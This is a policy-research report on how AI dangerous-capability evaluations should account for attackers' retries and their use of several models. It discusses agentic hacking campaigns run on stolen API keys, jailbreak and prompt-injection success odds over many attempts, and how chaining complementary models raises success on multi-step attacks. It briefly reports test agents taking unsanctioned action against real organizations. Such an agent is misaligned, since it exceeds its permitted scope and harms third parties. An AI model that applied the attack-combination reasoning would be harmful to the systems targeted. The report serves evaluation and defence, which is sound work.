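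Running so many agents is expensive. Trent reports that VAPOR PANDA's agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens on planning alone in one intrusion, though this count may include the same text reread many times. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) summarizes a separate CrowdStrike report from October on four attackers. Two of them had only simple software connecting a model to their tools, but still broke into numerous organizations. CrowdStrike concluded that the main barrier to running such campaigns at scale was the budget for tokens, not the engineering.

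Theft can remove that barrier. Anthropic found that the French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, which let software use a model and bill the key's owner. Another attacker stole keys for several providers' models from an AI vendor and switched to them for further attacks. One theft can therefore give an attacker both more tries and more models, although having keys for several models doesn't show that the attacker combined them.

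### What the case counts can't show

Three cases of division, four of replacement and two of comparison are too few to estimate how common each pattern is, and selective reporting makes the counts even harder to interpret. Anthropic says it reports the "most notable and novel" misuse it has found, not typical cases. An attack that uses several models is more notable than one that uses a single model, so it probably has a better chance of being reported.

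Selective publication could make the use of several models look much more common than it is. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 out of 1,000 operations use several models, and that companies publish 20% of those but only 2% of the rest. Readers would see 10 cases with several models and 19 with one, so over a third of the published cases would involve several models, compared with 5% of all operations.

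Other gaps lower the count of multi-model cases. Each provider sees only the traffic to its own models, so an operation that uses two companies' models can look like a single-model case to both. Anthropic's report describes a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic whose operator asked Claude to name real people as militants. Claude refused, and the operator continued without the names. If the operator had also taken the request to another company's model, Anthropic would probably not have known.

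Security firms and independent researchers can sometimes see more because they find an attacker's own files, but they mostly find the files of careless attackers. The Talos logs were accidentally exposed online, and Unit 42 discovered the hacker in Zhuhai because an AI agent had made the person's home directory public. More careful attackers could use more or fewer models, and these files can't show which.

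Commercial interests are another reason for caution. Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike sell protection against the attacks they describe, and Gambit announced $61 million in funding the same week its account of the Mexican intrusion appeared. AI companies have reasons to show that they catch misuse. These interests are more likely to affect which cases are published and how alarming they sound than whether the attacks happened. Some details also have support from a second company. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved, and OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that it had refused requests.

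Even a complete list of cases would not show how much the extra models helped. None of these accounts includes a comparison with a similar attacker who had only one model. The biology trials lacked this comparison too.

AI companies could at least improve the estimate of how common it is for attackers to use several models. OpenAI has already confirmed that an actor it disrupted was the same one Anthropic had reported. If providers routinely matched banned accounts like this, they could publish the share of known attackers who used more than one company's models. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports that in September, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers put the number of attackers using AI agents at 26 in 30 days. That count would be more useful here if it also recorded how many of the 26 used several models. It would still miss people who run open-weight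 models on their own computers, where no provider can see them.

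## How dangerous-capability evaluations should count tries and models

Attackers can retry, and some switch between companies' models, so a test that gives one model a single try can miss part of the threat. The main hacking tests that developers and governments published in 2026 give a model several tries at each task, although they count successes by different rules. These tests still evaluate each model as if it were the only one an attacker could use.

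### Current practice

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses two kinds of hacking test. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), it gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. It also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

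OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) relies partly on public benchmarks, including ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Anthropic has also run ExploitBench, and its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a set of biology tests. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single procedure for comparing models from different companies. It assumes an adversary who is scientifically literate but not an expert, has no laboratory, and can query a commercial API repeatedly.

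| Test | Tries per task | Budget | What counts | Other models available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 | 2.5 million tokens per try | Average success rate | No |
| AISI, The Last Ones | 10 | 100 million tokens per try | Average steps completed, and full completions | No |
| OpenAI, ExploitBench | 5 | Several reasoning settings | Every milestone reached in any try | No |
| OpenAI, SRE-Bench | 4 | Total tokens reported | Single-try rate, and solved at least once | No |
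| OpenAI, attacks on a real browser and operating system | Not given | Up to 64 subagents, successes after 12 to 41 hours | A working exploit | No |
| Anthropic, ExploitBench | 3 | Spending reported | Highest level in any try, and the average | No |
| Anthropic, virology questions | Several | Not given with the score | Average over all trials | No |
| Jin and colleagues, FUSE | Repeated queries | Access to a commercial API | Separate scores for knowledge, resistance to pressure and harmfulness | No |

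The rule for combining tries into a score can matter as much as the number of tries. In OpenAI's runs of ExploitBench, each flaw has 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control of the program. A model gets credit for every milestone it reaches in any of five tries, and full credit if one try ends in full control. If one try reached milestones 1 to 6 and another reached 1 to 4, 7 and 8, the model would get credit for eight, though neither try reached more than six. This is reasonable if an adversary can combine partial results from several tries, but the score doesn't describe any single try. Anthropic's chart showed the best of three tries beside the average.

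OpenAI also published results from Irregular, a security company that tests models. Astra solved nine of ten long hacking scenarios at least once. It succeeded in 59% of tries on average across all ten, or about two-thirds on those nine, so an attacker would rarely need more than a few tries at one of them. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six scenarios at least once and succeeded in 27% of tries on average overall and 45% on those six, so retries would help an attacker using Sol more than one using Astra.

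In one of its tests for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, OpenAI already counts attempts as an adversary would. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. Other figures in the same card are averages per attempt, which can look more reassuring than they should. For example, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to hijack it through instructions hidden in outside content. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once 88% of the time. The true figure would be lower if Astra's failures came from a few kinds of attack.

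No test in the table measures what a model adds for someone who already has access to other models. OpenAI's description of the threat covers repeated attempts and harmful work split across accounts, products and tools, but it tests capabilities as if the user had no other model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that assumptions about adversaries are routinely unstated or inconsistent. Zhang proposes that evaluators specify six attributes before testing, including the adversary's money, time horizon and prior knowledge, much as medical researchers register a trial's analysis in advance.

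### Choosing the number of tries

An evaluator who has specified an adversary can work out how many tries that person could use. The number depends on what the adversary can afford, whether they can recognize a success, and how many failures they can survive. The method below for combining these limits is this report's own.

The same money buys very different numbers of tries depending on the model. AISI put the price of a 100-million-token run on a simulated network at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being Chinese open-weight models. At those prices, $1,000 would pay for 11 runs with Opus 4.6, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with V4-Pro. But V4-Pro made the least progress of the three on the network, and 840 tries help little if each has almost no chance of success.

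An adversary who can check results automatically can improve an agent substantially on a small budget. Wei reports in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that about $36 of computing raised an agent's success rate on InterCode-CTF, a hacking benchmark, by over 40% compared with its baseline. Wei's team at Princeton used fairly simple methods, including retries. Wei attributes the gain partly to the clear signal an attacker gets when something works. The gains also depended on whether earlier actions left lasting changes in the target system, so Wei recommends assessing environments where changes persist separately from those where they don't.

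The risk of detection can limit an adversary more than money does. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of exposing the adversary and ending the campaign. However many tries they can afford, their chance of ever succeeding is at most

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If each try has a 5% chance of success (p = 5%) and no risk of detection, 60 tries give a 95% chance of at least one success. If one failure in a hundred is detected and ends the campaign, the chance of success can never exceed 84%, no matter how many tries are planned. If one failure in five does, the limit is 21%, and ten tries nearly reach it.

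| Task | Can the adversary recognize success? | Cost of a failure | Tries to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software they have a copy of | Yes, automatically | Little beyond computing | As many as the budget allows |
| Attacking a defended network | Usually | May alert the defenders | A few |
| Carrying out a laboratory procedure | Sometimes only after weeks | Time and materials | One to three |
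| Following expert advice they can't judge | No | Depends on the advice | One |

AISI's simulated networks belong in the first row, even though they test cyberattacks. They have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a model can fail nine times and still succeed on the tenth. Such a result is informative about undefended systems, but it could greatly overstate an attacker's chances against a monitored target.

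Ten tries can also be too few to estimate a persistent attacker's chance of success. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and AISI jointly tested the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven of ten for the best closed models. If Kimi K3's true success rate were 10%, an attacker would need 22 tries for a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. But one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%, so the chance of success in 22 tries could be anywhere from 5% to nearly 100%.

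The length of each try matters too. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with a limit of 50 million tokens per try. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million.

An attacker could instead spend the same 50 million tokens on 25 short tries. Those would solve 72% of the tasks if all were equally hard, but only 5% if the model solved the same few on every try. An evaluator therefore has to vary both the number of tries and their length.

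Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all tries divided by the number that succeed. As the token limit per try increases, this cost first falls and then rises, because very short tries seldom succeed and, beyond some point, extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The token limit with the lowest cost per success is a sensible one for modeling an adversary with little money. A well-funded adversary might accept a higher cost per success to solve harder tasks.

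Some evaluation rules are better for tracking progress than for judging risk. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how long a task models can complete with 80% reliability within a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps the limit low to make models comparable over time and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Requiring 80% reliability understates the threat further if an attacker can retry. An attacker with four independent tries would have about an 80% chance of at least one success on a task that the model solves 33% of the time.

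### When a second model matters

Suppose an adversary has 60 tries at one task and a choice of three models, which succeed on 5%, 3% and 2% of tries. Using the best model for all 60 tries gives the adversary a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Splitting the tries evenly among the three models lowers that chance to 87%, because 40 of the 60 tries go to weaker models.

The calculation assumes that tries are independent and that the adversary knows which model is best. An adversary who didn't know would succeed 83% of the time on average by picking one of the three at random and using only that model, and would do slightly better by spreading the tries across all three. But public benchmarks make the best model fairly easy to identify for many tasks, and an evaluator should probably assume that an adversary has read them.

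Variety can matter much more when a task has several steps and the models have different weaknesses.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| Model B | 30% | 30% | 90% | 8% |
| The better model at each step | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |

Both models look weak when tested separately. The 73% figure depends on the assumptions that success at one step doesn't affect the chances at the next, that each model can continue from the other's work, and that the adversary knows which model to use at each step. An adversary who chose a model at random at each step would still succeed 18% of the time, more than twice as often as with either model alone.

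Retries can sometimes replace the second model. If the adversary can recognize a success and start again after a failure, 16 complete tries with either model alone give a 74% chance of at least one success. A second model therefore helps most when failures have serious consequences and few retries are possible. Evaluators tend to run the fewest tests in these cases.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that combining models can enable misuse that testing each model alone would miss. It is unclear how often this matters with current models, because neither the trials with novices nor the reports of real attacks compared people who had several models with similar people who had one. Leading general-purpose models are probably seldom as complementary as A and B. On FrontierMath, for instance, pooling every model's runs in 2025 added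 only about 8 points to what the best single system had solved over repeated runs. Larger differences are more likely where models have different tools or refuse different requests.

Evaluators could test for complementary models without trying every combination. Where a task has natural stages, as The Last Ones does, they could start each model at each stage and record its success rate there. Multiplying the best rate from each stage would give a rough upper estimate for the whole task, and a few complete runs could show how much the success rate falls when one model takes over from another. Testing five models on four stages would take only 20 sets of runs, compared with 625 possible ways of assigning models to stages.

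### What a new model adds

Suppose an adversary can complete 40% of a set of tasks with the models already available. A new model completes 42% by itself, and all the models together complete 45%. The new model's marginal contribution is 5 percentage points. Its own score of 42% overstates the difference its release makes, because 37 of those points come from tasks that existing models could already complete. Subtracting 40 from 42 gives 2 points, which understates the difference, because the new model fails some tasks, 3% of the full set, that existing models complete.

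Both sides need the same number of tries, as in a trial of one model against several. If the existing models had 20 tries per task between them and the new model adds another 20, the evaluator should also measure how the existing models score with 20 more tries of their own. If the new model's tries raised the score from 40% to 45%, but extra tries by the existing models raised it only to 41%, the new model itself would account for 4 of the 5 points gained.

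Zhang describes marginal risk as how much a model adds to the risk from what is already available. There is a good case for basing release decisions on it. If a company withholds a model that gives attackers nothing new, legitimate users lose its benefits and nobody becomes safer. A high absolute score may also reflect knowledge an adversary could easily get elsewhere.

But every developer can then call its own share small. If eight companies in turn each release a model that adds 5 points, the total rises from 40% to 80%, and each can truthfully say it added 5 points. Overlap between models makes this worse. Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same week, and either model alone would have raised the total from 40% to 60%. Each model adds nothing given the other's release, but if both companies had waited, the total would have stayed at 40%.

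Developers already make a narrower comparison, with their own earlier models. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not exceed the chemical and biological risk of Claude Mythos 5, and later found that Mythos 5.1 had made modest gains over both. If the baseline moves with every release, a series of modest gains can add up to a large one that no single comparison shows. But Anthropic also has fixed thresholds. It conservatively assumes that these models could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons, so it applies matching safeguards.

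Reporting the total and the marginal contribution together would answer much of the objection. The 45% total is relevant to how much protection society needs, while the 5-point marginal contribution shows what one release changes. Evaluators could also publish the total rise since a fixed date, so that no developer could make the rise look small by choosing a recent baseline. In the example with two companies, that figure would include the 20 points that both marginal scores leave out.

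#### Open-weight models as a baseline

Open-weight models belong in any such baseline, because developers can't withdraw them or monitor how people use private copies. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading ones were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on the short tasks. On the simulated networks it matched Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few networks. The true lag may also be slightly shorter, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models. In December 2025, AISI had used outside data to estimate a gap of 4 to 8 months in general capabilities.

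The lag also depends on how evaluators count tries. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in July 2026, about three months after the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that also completed it. The lag between those two models is therefore about three months if one success is enough. It would be longer if based on typical performance. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 reached only step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while those models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

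If the 4-to-7-month lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, open-weight models would match its hacking ability between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce sudden jumps like the one it saw in closed models in April 2026. Still, a closed model probably gives attackers an advantage over freely available models for months rather than years, and an assessment of the closed model's marginal risk will go out of date about as fast.

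A baseline should include closed models only in the form that adversaries can use. AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' system-level safeguards when comparing those models with Kimi K3, which is the right way to measure maximum capability. But closed models without these safeguards would be the wrong baseline for deciding whether to release an open-weight model. The developer could argue that its model added nothing to what closed models can do, even if those models' safeguards stop most attackers from using that ability.

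### Objections to counting more tries and models

More tries and more models make tests more expensive. The cost can be manageable for computer-based tasks, but not for large laboratory trials with people. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. At that price, 20 tries at each of 100 tasks would cost $20,000. Testing three reference models the same way would cost another $60,000, but evaluators could reuse those results for every new model until they updated the set. They could also save money by concentrating tries on the hardest tasks, as Kazdan and colleagues did.

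Outside testers may find time and access harder to get than money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. Twenty tries per task would be impractical under those conditions, so a developer that wants credible outside tests has to provide more capacity and earlier access.

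Every extra run also carries some risk. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the internet. At that pooled rate of 8%, the chance of at least one incident in 20 runs would be 82%. Most of the actions came from a single model, so the rate will vary a lot between models. Still, an evaluator who plans ten times as many runs needs containment reliable enough to hold across all of them.

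Stating the adversary's budget mostly answers another objection, that the worst case has no limit. With enough tries, an adversary will eventually complete any task on which the model has some chance, so without a budget every model might seem dangerous. At $10 per try, a task that a model completes once in 1,000 tries costs about $10,000 per success, which many criminal groups could pay. If the model completes it once in a million tries, each success costs about $10 million, and an evaluator concerned with amateurs can reasonably ignore that risk.

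Even with budgets, it isn't easy to rule out a capability. Suppose an evaluator wants to be 95% confident that an adversary with 20 tries has less than a 10% chance of completing a task. The model's single-try success rate must then be below about 0.5%, and showing that takes roughly 570 tries without a success. At these levels of confidence and risk, the evaluator always needs about 28 times as many tries as the adversary. Zhang quotes the researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can reveal danger but cannot show that a system is safe.

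When developers can't rule out a capability, they often assume the model has it. OpenAI treated Astra as "High" capability in biology as a precaution, although it scored below the indicative threshold on one of the four relevant tests. This is a sensible way to handle a test that is too small to be reassuring. It also removes some of the incentive to run small tests, because a developer that wants to show its model is safe has to run enough tries.

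The available models also keep changing, which could make any multi-model result obsolete soon after publication. Evaluators can fix a reference set, give its date and exact versions, and update it on a schedule. Given AISI's estimate of the lag, twice a year seems a reasonable minimum. The exact version matters because a model can improve without a change of name. AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview performed better than the one it had tested earlier and became the first model to complete AISI's second simulated network.

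The winner's curse can also make evaluators overestimate danger if they pick the best of many elicitation settings on a small number of tasks. If ten settings each have a true success rate of 50% and their errors are independent, the highest measured score on 22 tasks will average about 66%. A skilled adversary would benefit from any real difference between settings, but not from chance variation in the evaluator's scores.

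On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, OpenAI reported the higher of two scores, 0.40 for Astra and 0.35 for a version trained not to refuse. The choice made no difference because both scores were well below the threshold of 0.60, but it could easily matter near a threshold, especially when combined with other cautious choices. On a test of practical biology knowledge, OpenAI also calculated an upper limit by counting refusals as correct answers, which raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the 80% threshold. A test that combines a setting that scored well by chance, the best of several tries and full credit for refusals may not reflect what any real adversary could do.

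Retesting the chosen setting on fresh tasks removes, on average, the luck involved in choosing it, and can also reduce the effect of leaked or familiar answers. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI thought this might be inflated, partly because in one case the model had used a different, known flaw from memory. OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws, so familiarity can't explain its whole advantage.

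### A reporting format

This report proposes the format below. It combines practices that OpenAI, AISI and Irregular already use separately, and adds the marginal comparison that the published tests lack. The hypothetical example uses 100 hacking tasks whose results an adversary could check automatically.

| Item | What to report | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Budget, skills, means of checking and risk of detection | An amateur with $200 per task and a private copy of the software |
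| Single-try rate | Average over all tries, with refusals listed separately | 22%, with refusals in 3% of tries |
| Success curve | Share of tasks solved at least once as tries increase | 34% after 5 tries, 38% after 10, 42% after 20 |
| Reference set | Exact models, versions, date and safeguards | Three named models as of July 1, with 20 tries per task in total, solve 40% |
| Marginal gain | Result with the new model added, and with the same number of extra tries for the reference set | 45% with the new model and 41% without it, a gain of 4 points |
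| Cost | Price per try and per success | $10 per try, or $45 per success |
| Fresh tasks | Result of the chosen setting on tasks not used to choose it | 39% after 20 tries |

The success curve lets readers apply the result to other adversaries. Readers worried about a network with good defenses can use the success rate for one or a few tries, while those worried about attacks on downloadable software can use the rate for 20. If the curve is still rising steeply at the last point, the evaluator should run more tries or say that the result is only a lower bound.

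A margin of error matters most for the marginal gain, because that figure depends on few tasks. If the new model is the only one to solve 5 of the 100 tasks, the 95% interval for its contribution runs from about 2 to 11 points, before any correction for extra tries. With only 20 tasks, a single lucky success would look like a 5-point gain. For small test sets, evaluators should report the range and avoid using the marginal gain alone to justify a release.

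Some of these results may be too useful to attackers to publish in full, particularly details of which models make up for each other's weaknesses. Developers could give the task-level data to government institutes and publish only the totals. OpenAI already does something similar with its safeguards, keeping a fuller report internally and publishing a summary without the details that could help an attacker. Government institutes are better placed than any one company to handle the reference set, since they already test models from several developers and have no product of their own to compare.
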